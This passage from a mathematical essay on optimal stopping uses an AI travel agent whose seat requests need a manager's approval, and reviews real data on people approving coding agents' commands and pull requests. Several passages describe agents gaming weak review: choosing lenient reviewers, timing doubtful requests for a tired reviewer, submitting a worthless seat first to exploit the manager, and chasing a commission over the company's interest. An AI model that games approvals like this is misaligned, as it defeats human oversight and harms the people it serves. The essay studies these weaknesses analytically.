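They therefore compare the chooser with someone who also pays to find out. For the flight agent, that person knows every seat's value from the start and can submit the seats in any order, but pays $c$ for each request and doesn't know the answers in advance. The agent can secure half of what that person nets on average.

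The proof turns the cost of asking into a discount on the seat. If the manager approves a seat with probability $p_i$, paying $c$ for each request costs the same on average as paying $c/p_i$ for each approval. We can therefore treat requests as free and count the seat as worth

$$X_i - \frac{c}{p_i}.$$

The agent ignores seats whose value after the discount is negative and applies an ordinary threshold to the rest. The classical theorem then guarantees half of the average best approved value after the discount. The person who can choose the order gets that full average by asking for the seats from best to worst.

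With a cost of €10 per request, a €300 seat with a 90% chance of approval counts as €289, and a €380 seat with a 10% chance counts as only €280. The cost can also make doubtful seats not worth submitting. In the earlier example with a discerning manager, submitting one gained the agent €18 on average (an 18% chance of approval times an average gain of €100), so the agent should stop submitting them if a request costs more than €18.

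#### Differences instead of ratios

Another approach is to limit the difference between the two averages. According to *Online Pen Testing* (2022), in 1990 Jones first studied a fixed charge for every candidate seen and found sharp limits on the difference. Kösters (2004), in *Difference prophet inequalities for [0,1]-valued i.i.d. random variables with cost for observations*, completes the theory for candidates with the same distribution and values between 0 and 1. The prophet's average exceeds the chooser's by less than $1/e$, or about 0.37, whatever the charge and the number of candidates, but the ratio of the two averages has no such limit.

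Samuel-Cahn published this bound in 1992, but four years later Harten found a gap in the proof and showed that some of her more detailed bounds were wrong. For a charge $c$ of at most one half, the worst case is a candidate that is worth 1 with probability $c$ and 0 otherwise.

This applies to the flight agent if all seats have the same value and the agent submits every one until the manager approves. Suppose each seat is worth €1,000, she approves one in ten, and a request costs €100. With ten or more seats, the agent nets zero on average and Kösters' prophet about €314. But that prophet also pays for every request up to the one that succeeds. A prophet who skips the refusals and asks once would net close to €900 if many seats came up. As the approval probability and the cost shrink together, the gap between this second prophet and the agent approaches €1,000, so a bound on the gap is useful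 only if the prophet also has to pay for refused requests.

Esfandiari and colleagues leave open what happens if the cost of opening a box rises with the number already opened. The same difficulty arises when the manager's answers change as she gets tired.

### When each request changes the next answer

Suppose the manager approves candidate $i$ with probability $p_i(k)$, where $k$ is the number of requests she has already had that evening. The agent then has to know both $k$ and which seat is next in order to work out the value of continuing.

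Let $V_i(k)$ be what it expects when candidate $i$ is about to arrive after $k$ requests. Letting the seat go leaves $k$ unchanged, while a refusal raises it by one, so

$$V_i(k) = E\big[\max\big(V_{i+1}(k),\; p_i(k)X_i + (1-p_i(k))\,V_{i+1}(k+1)\big)\big].$$

The agent can still work backwards from the last seat. With $n$ seats, it calculates at most $n$ values for each position. A limit of $m$ requests is the special case in which $p_i(k)$ drops to zero once $k$ reaches $m$.

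Rearranging again, the agent should submit when

$$X_i \;\ge\; V_{i+1}(k+1) + \frac{V_{i+1}(k) - V_{i+1}(k+1)}{p_i(k)}.$$

Suppose there are two seats in an evening. The manager approves the first request she receives with probability 80%, and a second with probability 40%. The second seat is certain to be worth €500, so its expected value is €400 to an agent that hasn't asked for anything yet and €200 to one that has already been refused.

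If the first seat is worth €430, submitting it brings in an average of €344 from approvals. The other 20% of the time, the agent goes on to the second seat with a tired manager, which adds an average of €40. The total of €384 is less than the €400 the agent can expect by saving its request for the second seat, so it should wait. The first seat would have to be worth at least €450 to justify submitting it. If the manager never tired, €400 would be enough, because the agent could still expect €400 from the second seat after a refusal.

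Fatigue matters most for seats with poor odds. If the manager would approve the first seat only 10% of the time, the seat would have to be worth at least €2,200 to justify a request. At €2,000, submitting it would bring in only €380 on average.

Fatigue can also limit the agent's chances however many seats it submits. Suppose the manager approves the first request with probability 10%, and the probability halves after every refusal. Even with unlimited requests, the agent gets an approval on only about 19% of evenings. If there are enough seats, all of equal value, a prophet who knew her answers and could make any seat the first request of the evening would succeed almost every time. The agent therefore can't guarantee more than about 19% of the prophet's average.

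A tired manager may instead approve more, because she stops reading the requests. Suppose she approves the first request with a 40% chance and the second with an 80% chance. The €500 seat is then worth €200 to an agent that hasn't asked yet and €400 to one that has been refused once. According to the formula, the agent should submit the first seat whatever it is worth. Submitting even a worthless seat raises the agent's average from €200 to €240, because the manager refuses it 60% of the time and the agent then expects €400 from the second. On the other 40% of evenings, the company ends up with the worthless seat.

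## How do people review what AI agents submit?

So far we have made up the manager's habits. Records of people reviewing the work of real agents come mostly from software development, where agents ask permission to run commands and propose changes to code. We can use these records to check whether approval depends on quality, whether one answer affects the next, and whether reviewers keep the same standards over time.

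### Permission prompts

With manual permissions, the coding agent Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. The 97% approval rate used earlier comes from these prompts, and the 39% rejection rate comes from the plans that Claude Code presents to users. Anthropic published both figures in August 2026 to argue for replacing manual review with an automated check, so it had a reason to look for weaknesses in human review.

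Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To see how people respond to a bad request, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

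Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers used a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But people who know they are being watched might take more care than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't follow anyone through a session.

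As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore excludes everything that users had approved in advance.

### Code changes on GitHub

GitHub is a website where developers store and share code. To change somebody else's project, a developer or an agent opens a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge the change or close the request. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents in 2,807 popular projects. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging, and left 6.9% open.

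The merge rate varied widely between agents. Maintainers merged 82.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% of those from Devin and 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot. The rate also varied with the task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that maintainers merged 92% of Codex's documentation changes but only 27% of Copilot's performance improvements. These data end in August 2025, so the rates for current agents may be quite different.

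Acceptance rates may differ between agents partly because of who makes the decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under the account of the developer who uses them. When such a request was merged, that developer had usually merged it (81% of the time for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code). Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so somebody else has to approve their requests. Of the requests that had been decided, 73% were accepted for Codex, 50% for Copilot and 30% for Devin. Cursor doesn't fit the pattern, since only 42% of its requests were accepted.

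Unlike the travel manager, a developer who asked for a change may hardly review it before merging it. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, Codex tried to stop an audio program from recalculating its frequency display every time the user zoomed in. The owner merged the change four minutes after opening the request. But the new code checked whether it could reuse earlier results by comparing the audio with a field that it never set, so the program kept recalculating.

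### Reasons for rejection

A rejected pull request may still contain good code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, manually reviewed 717 pull requests, 353 rejected and 364 merged. Two people classified each case independently.

| Reason for rejection | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's change failed, for example in automated tests | 126 | 35.7% |
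| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a newer version or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Workflow reasons account for 47% of rejections that have a visible reason. They explained 45% of the rejections of Devin's submissions but only 17% of Codex's.

Other studies differ on how common each reason is. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a study in which most rejected requests had been abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. In another study, of rejected requests with review comments, most of the problems were functional failures. Both results could be true if reviewers tend to comment when the code is wrong and say nothing when they lose interest.

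These reasons matter for the theory because they determine what kind of uncertainty the agent faces. If a project closes requests that nobody had time to read, it treats good and bad changes alike, much like our coin-flipping manager. But the chance that a request is rejected as a duplicate depends on what else has been submitted, so those decisions aren't independent.

Maintainers can also ask for a better version, which the flight model doesn't allow. Of the merged requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 15.4% needed visible help from a reviewer. The agent revised its work after feedback in half of those cases, and the reviewer changed the code directly in the other half. Nachuma and Zibran examined 60 requests, some of them hand-picked, and all 30 that were merged had gone through a round of specific feedback and revision. That can't be typical, since Peralta and colleagues saw no such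 exchange in 79% of merged requests, but it shows that maintainers may merge a request they first refused.

### Does approval depend on quality?

Human approval is often only weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe commands and, like Anthropic's testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About one in 1,120 approved commands is then dangerous. At the refusal rate testers showed after 50 prompts, the figure is one in 1,020. These estimates are rough because they combine data from real users and paid testers.

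Experienced professionals may not do much better with hard cases. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses data from an experiment in which loan officers from Indian banks judged old loan applications. A loan counted as bad if the bank had originally refused it or the borrower had failed to repay it. The officers approved 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones. About two thirds of the applications were good. At those rates, the officers would approve 156 of 200 good loans and 62 of 100 bad ones, so the share of good loans would rise only from 67% of applications to 72% of approvals.

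Qi and colleagues tested the quality of agents' code by running it. Of the rejected changes submitted with a measured improvement, they managed to run 23, and only six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement. Of 30 merged changes, 18 achieved the improvement they claimed, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover.

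Qi and colleagues don't compare 6 out of 23 with 18 out of 30 to judge whether maintainers pick the better changes, because they chose the two samples differently and used a stricter test for the merged changes. They have better evidence from 40 pairs of changes, each with one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same project. A language model that didn't know the outcomes chose the merged change in 33 of the pairs. The merged changes therefore differed visibly from the rejected ones, but the model may favour the same changes as people without being any better at recognising faster code.

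Tests and measurements ought to show whether a change works, but they had little to do with whether maintainers merged it. Merged and rejected changes were about equally likely to include tests, and rejected ones were slightly more likely to report a measurement. Maintainers favoured changes that removed a larger share of old code over changes that mostly added new code. Rahman and colleagues found a similar mismatch between acceptance rates and the quality of agents' descriptions of their work. Codex had the highest acceptance rate, but a classifier rated only 32% of its descriptions as good, the lowest share of the five agents.

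Reviewers can still contribute knowledge that an agent lacks. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% mentioned existing code outside the proposed change. For example, one reviewer pointed out that a function defined elsewhere in the project was the more common choice. Similarly, the flight agent would benefit from a manager who knows about a strike at the connecting airport.

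When approval is only weakly related to quality, an agent can raise its approval rate without submitting anything better, for example by choosing more lenient reviewers or saving doubtful requests for late in a session. A company that trains its agent on approvals should therefore measure quality separately. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses a similar design. Each agent gets 213 to 276 comparisons in which people voted on its model's answers, and uses them to improve the model. The study then evaluates the new model both on held-out data and by people's votes. It also calculates ratings with and without correcting for the style of the answers, since people may vote for style as well as substance.

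### Does one answer affect the next?

Qi and colleagues found that a project's earlier decisions predicted the next one better than any feature of the change itself that they measured. Maintainers accepted 33% of changes in projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier requests from agents, and 84% in projects that had merged over 90%. The acceptance rate also varied with the agent's own record in the project, from 37% for agents new to the project to 70% for agents with at least 20 merged requests there.

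This doesn't prove that one approval causes another, because some projects may welcome agents while others don't, or agents may do better work in projects that suit them. But even if a project decides on each request separately, an agent that doesn't know the project's type should learn from refusals, as it would with a manager of unknown type. Suppose the project is equally likely to be one that accepts 33% of requests or one that accepts 84%. The agent's first request then has a 58.5% chance of approval. After two refusals, the project is probably the stricter type, and the third request's chance falls to about 36%. An agent that treated the answers as independent would still expect 58.5%.

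Chen and colleagues tested whether one decision directly affects the next. They studied 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges, the loan officers' experiment, and about 1.5 million calls by baseball umpires on whether a pitch was a strike. In all three settings, people were less likely to say yes if they had just said yes.

| Reviewers | Drop in the chance of a yes after a yes | Larger drops in some cases |
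|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 points for similar cases on the same day, leaving out judges who nearly always decide the same way |
| Loan officers on flat pay | 8 points | 23 points for officers who approve 30–70% of loans |
| Baseball umpires | 0.9 points | 2.1 points after two strikes in a row, with no other pitch in between |

Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain this. Courts assigned asylum cases to judges at random, the experimenters shuffled the loan files, and cameras recorded where each pitch went. Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one due. A judge who has just granted asylum would then expect the next case to be weaker. The researchers can't rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks worse because the one before it was good.

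The loan experiment has a weakness. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this had good reason to alternate. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone noticed, because the effect was weaker when officers earned more for correct answers, whereas officers who had spotted the pattern would have used it more.

Juries seem to do the opposite. *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2019) studied more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at London's Old Bailey in the 18th and 19th centuries. A guilty verdict made the same jury between 6.7% and 14.1% more likely to convict in its next trial. So we can't assume that a reviewer's next answer will tend to differ from the last one.

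None of these people were reviewing an AI agent's work, but we can work out how the same habits would affect the flight agent. Its search ends at the first approval, so within one evening only refusals can affect later answers. If the manager is more lenient after a refusal, the agent's average result can only improve. If, like the juries, she tends to repeat her previous decision, each refusal makes her less likely to approve later seats, and the agent should be choosier about what it submits first.

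Submitting a worthless seat first worked with the tired manager, but it could easily backfire if a refusal raises the odds of approval only as much as it did for the loan officers. Suppose the manager approves 50% of first requests and 58% of requests that follow a refusal. A €500 seat is then worth €250 on average as a first request and €290 after a refusal. If there is a 20% chance that she would approve the worthless seat, submitting it first would earn only €232 on average, which is 80% of €290.

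### Do reviewers keep the same standards?

Anthropic's experiment suggests that people review less carefully as a session goes on. Testers became more likely to approve a dangerous command as the number of prompts grew. This matches the case in fatigue theory where a manager approves more because she has stopped reading. We don't know from the experiment whether testers also became more likely to approve safe commands, which most people approve anyway.

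Habits change over longer periods too. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may just be tired of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes people's declining attention to "approval fatigue" and gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made better requests.

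On GitHub, the acceptance rate for agents' performance changes was close to zero from January to April 2025, then stayed between 53% and 69% each month. Nearly all of the early changes came from Devin, so the rise may reflect a change in which agents were submitting more than a change in maintainers' standards. Either way, an agent that estimated its odds of acceptance in March would have had far too low an estimate by June.

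Reviewers can be more consistent when they have a reason to be accurate, more experience, more time or a clearer case. When the loan officers were paid for accuracy, the effect of the previous decision was too small to distinguish from zero, although officers with moderate approval rates still showed a drop of about 5 points. The previous decision also had less effect on more experienced judges and officers, and on officers who spent longer on a file. Among umpires, the effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones. A manager is therefore more likely to judge a seat on its merits if the request states them clearly and she has time to read it.

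### Why an approval rate isn't enough

These approval rates can't be used directly as $p$ in the bound of $p/(1+p)$ against the unreviewed prophet, because they are averages and $p$ is the minimum approval probability. If users always approve 97 routine commands out of 100 and always refuse the other three, the approval rate is 97% but the minimum probability is zero.

In the GitHub data, some groups of pull requests have acceptance rates far below the average. If every pull request had a 71.5% chance of acceptance, the bound would be 0.42. For Copilot's performance improvements, which have a 27% acceptance rate, it would be 0.21. Qi and colleagues also found that maintainers accepted only three of 48 changes from accounts with no recognised connection to the project. At that rate the bound would be 0.06, but that rate is also an average, and some of those changes may have had no chance of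 acceptance.

Approval rates also depend on what the agent chooses to submit. If Claude Code asked only about risky commands, its users would probably approve a smaller share of its requests, even if their standards stayed the same. An agent that changes what it submits can't rely on the approval rate from its old requests.

Most of these submissions don't compete for one place either. Pull requests, like a coding agent's commands, rarely rule one another out. They do compete when two fix the same problem, which is why duplicates appear among the reasons for rejection. Plans are more like the flight search, since a user usually needs only one plan for a task and can ask for another after refusing the first. But a refused plan doesn't become unavailable, as a seat does when a flight fills up, so the agent can revise it and try again.

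## What if the agent does not know the odds?

So far the agent has known the odds, or at least enough to calculate $M$, the average of the best approved value. In practice it has to estimate $M$ from past trips, and sometimes there are none.

### The cost of a wrong threshold

The threshold proof showed that a threshold $t$ guarantees the smaller of $t$ and $M-t$. A threshold 20% too high therefore still guarantees $0.4M$, but the guarantee falls to zero when the threshold is double the right value. For example, if the evening's only seat is always worth €100 and the manager always approves it, the right threshold is €50. An agent with a threshold even slightly above €100 never books anything.

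Setting the threshold far too low does less damage than setting it far too high. A threshold at half the right level still guarantees $M/4$, and one at a tenth of the right level guarantees $M/20$. The agent may book a poor seat, but any seat it books is worth at least $t$. If the threshold is too high, the agent may never book at all.

Overrating the chance of approval is more dangerous than underrating it. By the same argument as for an agent that ignores approval, an agent that overrates each seat's chance by a factor of at most $c$ keeps a share of at least $1 - c/2$, a bound that reaches zero at $c = 2$. If it underrates the chance by the same factor, it keeps $1/(2c)$.

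For example, suppose an agent learns from its log that its manager approves 90% of ordinary seats. An ordinary seat worth €200 comes first, followed by a business-class seat worth €600, which she would approve only 10% of the time. If the agent assumes 90% for both seats, it estimates $M$ at €558 and sets its threshold at €279. It then skips the first seat and averages €60, or 27% of the prophet's €222. With the correct threshold of €111, it would submit the first seat, submit the second if she rejected the first, and average €186.

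If the agent knows only that $M$ lies between $L$ and $H$, its safest threshold is

$$t = \frac{LH}{L+H}, \qquad \text{which secures a share of at least } \frac{L}{L+H}.$$

This makes the guarantee the same at both ends of the range. If $M$ is between €200 and €600, the threshold is €150 and the guarantee is 25%. A threshold of half the midpoint, €200, would guarantee nothing if $M$ turned out to be €200.

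### One past evening is enough

*Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg, 2019) shows that the agent can also do without an estimate of $M$ if it has one past value from each seat's distribution. It sets its threshold at the highest of these values and takes the first seat whose value exceeds it. This guarantees at least half of the prophet's average, the same as with full knowledge of the distributions.

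To see why, suppose for now that the manager approves everything. Draw two values for each seat and toss a coin to decide which belongs to last evening and which to tonight. Say the first seat's values are €500 and €300, and the second's are €400 and €100. The four outcomes are equally likely:

| Tonight | Last evening | Threshold | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500, €400 | €300, €100 | €300 | €500 | at least €400 |
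| €500, €100 | €300, €400 | €400 | €500 | €500 |
| €300, €400 | €500, €100 | €500 | €400 | €0 |
| €300, €100 | €500, €400 | €500 | €300 | €0 |

The prophet averages €425 and the agent at least €225.

In general, sort all the values from highest to lowest, $W_1, W_2, \dots$, and let $W_{k+1}$ be the first that belongs to the same seat as an earlier one. The top $k$ values come from different seats, so their coin tosses are independent. The prophet gets $W_j$ if it falls on tonight and everything above it fell on last evening, so its average is

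$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{W_j}{2^j} + \frac{W_{k+1}}{2^k}.$$

The agent gets at least $W_j$ if the top $j$ values all fall on tonight and the next one on last evening. It therefore averages at least

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{W_j}{2^{j+1}} + \frac{W_k}{2^k}.$$

Since $W_k$ is at least $W_{k+1}$, this is at least half of the prophet's average. The bound holds for every possible set of values, so it holds overall.

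An agent that knows the odds should set its threshold at half of the expected maximum, but an agent that relies on last evening's best value should not halve it. Jack Wang (2018), in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples*, shows that multiplying that value by any constant other than 1 destroys the guarantee. Suppose the first seat is always worth €100, and the second is worth €1 million one evening in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Last evening's best was almost always €100, so an agent that halves it almost always takes the first seat and averages €199, or 2% of the prophet's €10,099. An agent that uses the full value as its threshold and breaks ties with a coin toss skips the first seat about half the time and averages €5,049.50, exactly half of the prophet's average.

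More samples can weaken the agent's guarantee if it doesn't know which evening each one came from. *Prophet Inequality from Samples* (Ezra, 2024) proves that one half is then no longer attainable. If the agent always uses the sample of a certain rank as its threshold, the best possible guarantee is 43.3%. An agent that knows which samples belong to which evening can avoid this loss by using samples from only one evening.

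### Missing verdicts

When the manager can refuse, the agent needs to know the value of each past seat and whether she would have approved it. The agent's own records rarely include all of this. In the example with five seats, the agent with a minimum of €200 stopped at the third, worth €250, and never learned that the manager would also have approved the fifth, worth €320. Its record therefore gives a threshold of €250 for the next evening, whereas a complete record would give €320.

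The agent's estimate of $M$ is too low if it counts every missing verdict as a refusal, and too high if it counts them all as approvals. Extrapolating from the seats it did submit can also mislead it, because the discerning manager's 90% approval rate came only from excellent seats.

Low estimates usually do less damage, but they can perpetuate themselves. Suppose an agent sets its threshold at half its average past result. In the example with the €1 million seat, it takes €100 on the first evening, sets its threshold at €50, and takes €100 every evening after that. It gets 1% of the prophet's average, and it cannot detect the mistake from its records.

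The agent can fill the gaps with test submissions. If there are five seats an evening, it can spend five evenings on tests, submitting only the first seat on the first evening, only the second on the next, and so on. This gives it one approved value, possibly zero, from each distribution. The values can come from different evenings as long as the seats are independent and the odds stay the same. The agent can then use the highest value as its threshold.

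The tests are expensive because the company has to buy any seat that the manager approves. The agent's total over the five evenings is only guaranteed to match, on average, what a prophet gets in one. The agent should repeat the tests from time to time, since one unlucky set of values would otherwise leave it with a bad threshold permanently. Asking the manager afterwards whether she would have approved the skipped seats is cheaper, but she may answer a hypothetical question less carefully than a real one.

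### Learning over many evenings

An agent that searches every evening can also learn as it goes. Researchers measure its regret, the total amount by which it falls short of the best policy that knows the odds but not the future. If regret grows more slowly than the number of evenings $T$, the average shortfall per evening tends to zero, so in the long run the agent averages as much as that policy, which gets at least half of what the prophet gets.

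*Bandit Algorithms for Prophet Inequality and Pandora's Box* (Gatmiry, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is possible even if the learner sees only the value it ends up with each time. With $n$ candidates and values between 0 and 1, the learner's regret is at most of order $n^3\sqrt{T}\log T$. The result carries over to the flight agent, which doesn't need to see the manager's answers in advance. The agent can therefore learn without knowing the approval odds or seeing the missing verdicts.

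However, with five seats and ignoring constant factors, the bound is not useful until the agent has searched for several million evenings. The odds also have to stay the same. If an adversary can choose new values every evening, regret grows in proportion to $T$, even for a learner that sees everything afterwards.

The agent can learn faster if it sees every value up to the point where it stops. It can let every seat pass for the first $m$ evenings and then settle on the policy that looks best. The trial loses at most $m$ times the highest possible value, and the chosen policy then falls short by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ per evening. With the best choice of $m$, regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. *Optimal No-Regret Learning for Repeated Prophet Inequality* (Kun Wang, 2026) reduces this to about $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic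 factors, regret over a thousand evenings would be about 32 times the highest value instead of 100 times.

The agent must explore without losing too much value. Suppose the seats' values are the same every night and fall steadily over the evening, so the agent should always take the first. An optimistic learner allows for a small chance that each later seat is worth far more. With many seats, these chances add up, so it keeps searching to the end. Wang's algorithm instead explores with policies it already knows are nearly optimal, and mixes them so that it reaches late seats often enough. An evening that reaches a late seat also reveals all the earlier ones, so the number of seats adds only a logarithmic factor. As its estimates improve, the algorithm repeatedly halves the loss it allows.

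Wang's learner would also need the value of each skipped seat, which depends on whether the seat would have been approved or refused. If the flight agent knows the approval odds, it can again simulate these decisions with weighted coin tosses. Otherwise, Wang's result doesn't apply directly.

Learning can also conflict with doing well every evening. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2025), in *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping*, consider a learner that sees values only up to its stopping point and must, with high probability, do at least as well each time as a given baseline rule. For some baselines, its regret is then at least of order $T/\log T$, so it hardly learns. To match the baseline reliably, it has to avoid the uncertain choices that would teach it something. If it sees the whole sequence after each search, it can match the single-sample rule each time with high probability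 and still keep its regret to about $\sqrt{T}$.

A company that can't see the seats it missed has to accept worse results for individual travellers on some evenings while the agent learns.

### When the agent can only rank the seats

Suppose the agent has no records and knows only how each seat ranks against the earlier ones. If the seats come in random order and the manager approves each with the same known probability $p$, the agent can use the rule that Smith found in 1975 for an employer whose job offers may be refused.

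Let $\tau$ be the share of a long list that the rule passes over before it starts submitting each new best. To find its chance of securing the best candidate of all, let time run from 0 to 1. At time $s$, new bests appear at rate $1/s$, and each ends the search with probability $p$. The chance that the agent is still searching at time $t$ is therefore $(\tau/t)^p$. The best candidate is equally likely to come at any time, so the agent secures it with probability

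$$\int_\tau^1 p\left(\frac{\tau}{t}\right)^p dt = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(\tau^p - \tau).$$

This is largest at $\tau = p^{1/(1-p)}$, where the probability of success is also $p^{1/(1-p)}$. This gives the earlier figures of 25% for $p = 1/2$ and about 37% ($1/e$) as $p$ approaches 1.

The rule tolerates mistakes about $p$ much better than a threshold in euros does. An agent that expects the manager to approve everything, when she approves half, skips 37% of the seats instead of 25%. Its chance of getting the best seat falls only from 25% to 23.9%.

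But Smith's employer counts the second-best applicant as worthless, whereas the engineer would be happy with the second-best seat. Perez-Salazar and colleagues therefore look for a policy that does well at securing one of the top $k$ candidates, whatever the value of $k$. For each $k$, they divide the probability that the policy succeeds by the probability that at least one of those $k$ candidates would accept. The policy's robust ratio is the lowest of these ratios.

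A policy with a robust ratio of $\gamma$ also gets, on average, at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the prophet's average value, whatever each rank is worth, provided a better rank is never worth less than a worse one. This is because any such set of values is a sum of bonuses for choosing from the top one, the top two, and so on, and the policy gets at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the prophet's average for each bonus.

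For $p$ above about 0.594, Smith's rule also has the best robust ratio, which for long lists is $p^{p/(1-p)}$. For smaller $p$, the exact value of the best robust ratio is unknown, but it is at least 46.6%.

| Chance of approval | Best robust ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | between 46.6% and 74.5% |
| 50% | between 46.6% and 50% |
| 80% | 41.0% |
| 100% | 36.8% |

The guarantee is higher with a stricter manager because each refusal lets the agent see more of the list before it commits. Perez-Salazar and colleagues compare this to an extra sample. With a strict manager, the agent should also request more seats, not only the best so far. If she approves 30% of requests, their policy has the agent skip the first 28% of seats. The agent then requests every new best, about half of the seats that rank second so far, about a quarter of those that rank third, and so on.

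### Seeing values without knowing their distribution

If all the values come from one unknown distribution and the manager approves everything, an agent that sees values in euros can't guarantee more than the same $1/e$ as one that sees only ranks. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* by showing that an adversary can make the numbers useless. For any stopping rule, there is an infinite set of values on which the rule reacts to a new best in almost the same way, whatever the actual numbers are. The adversary uses only these values and makes one of them so large that the others are negligible. The agent then has little more to go on than Smith's employer, who sees only ranks.

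Knowing a list of possible distributions doesn't help much either. *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2020) shows that the limit remains $1/e$ if the distribution is drawn from a known finite list, but leaves open whether a short list would help. AmaniHamedani and colleagues have since shown that it does, although the advantage over $1/e$ shrinks quickly as the list grows.

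Past data doesn't raise the limit above $1/e$ if the number of past values is tiny compared with the number of seats $n$. With $n-1$ past values, the rule in the 2018 paper guarantees $1 - 1/e$, about 63%. The agent uses the highest past value as its threshold for the first seat. If it doesn't take that seat, it adds the seat's value to the pool, removes a value at random, and uses the highest remaining value as the threshold for the second seat.

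At each step the pool behaves like a fresh set of $n-1$ values, so the agent takes the current seat with probability $1/n$. A seat it takes is the best of $n$ draws, so it is worth as much on average as the prophet's result. The guarantee is therefore the probability that the agent takes a seat at all, which is $1-(1-1/n)^n$. With a large enough multiple of $n$ past values, Rubinstein and colleagues get as close as desired to 74.5%, the best possible guarantee when the distribution is known.

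### A forecast that may be wrong

A company might instead buy a forecast of tonight's seats or have a model predict them. The agent loses its guarantee if it trusts the forecast completely and the forecast is wrong, but it gains nothing from a correct forecast if it ignores it.

If the forecast gives a value for each seat, the agent can't do much better than choose at random between following the forecast and using an ordinary threshold. Doing each half the time guarantees a share of 75% if the forecast is right and 25% if it is wrong. According to *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026), when the forecast can be wrong in any way, no strategy's two guarantees can add up to more than 100%.

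The agent has better options if all the seats share one distribution and the forecast describes it. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) divides the search into three phases. In the first phase, the agent takes nothing. In the second, it takes a seat only if that seat is the best so far and beats a minimum calculated from the forecast. In the third, it takes any seat that is the best so far.

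The agent secures 25% however bad the forecast is if the middle phase runs from 12% to 70% of the way through the evening. A bad forecast can set the minimum so high that the agent takes nothing in this phase, or so low that it takes any new best. The agent then behaves as if it had used Smith's rule with a waiting period of 70% or 12%, and either secures 25%. If the forecast is right, the agent secures 64%, compared with 49% for a coin toss between trusting the forecast fully and using Smith's rule, with the same 25% protection.

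*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) independently develops a similar rule but lets the minimum fall during the middle phase. Kehne and Kesselheim prove that no rule can guarantee an agent both 74.5% with a correct forecast and $1/e$ with a wrong one.

These guarantees assume that the manager approves everything, but they also hold for approved values if the agent knows her approval odds and uses them to fill in the missing verdicts at random.

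A forecast that is nearly right can be as dangerous as one that is far off. Suppose a hundred seats come up each evening, and the forecast is that none is worth more than €100. If each seat has a one in 10,000 chance of being worth €1 million, the forecast is wrong about only 0.01% of seats, but the prophet averages about €10,000, not the €100 or less that the forecast implies. On most evenings no €1 million seat comes up, so the agent sees nothing that contradicts the forecast.

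## Whom does the guarantee serve if the agent wants something else?

So far the agent has valued each seat as the company does. Now suppose that it belongs to a booking service and maximises the service's commission. The earlier theorems then guarantee the agent at least half of the commission that a prophet would collect. This guarantee may be of no use to the company. Say a seat worth €10 to the company pays a commission of €50, a seat worth €400 pays €5, and the manager would approve either. An agent that books the €10 seat collects as much commission as the prophet would, but the company misses the €400 seat.

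We therefore give each seat two values. $X_i$ is what the seat is worth to the company, and $B_i$ is what the agent gains if the manager approves it. $B_i$ could be a commission or any other score that the agent maximises. We also no longer treat the manager's answers as chance events. She decides before the search which seats she will approve, and tells the agent.

### A minimum announced in advance

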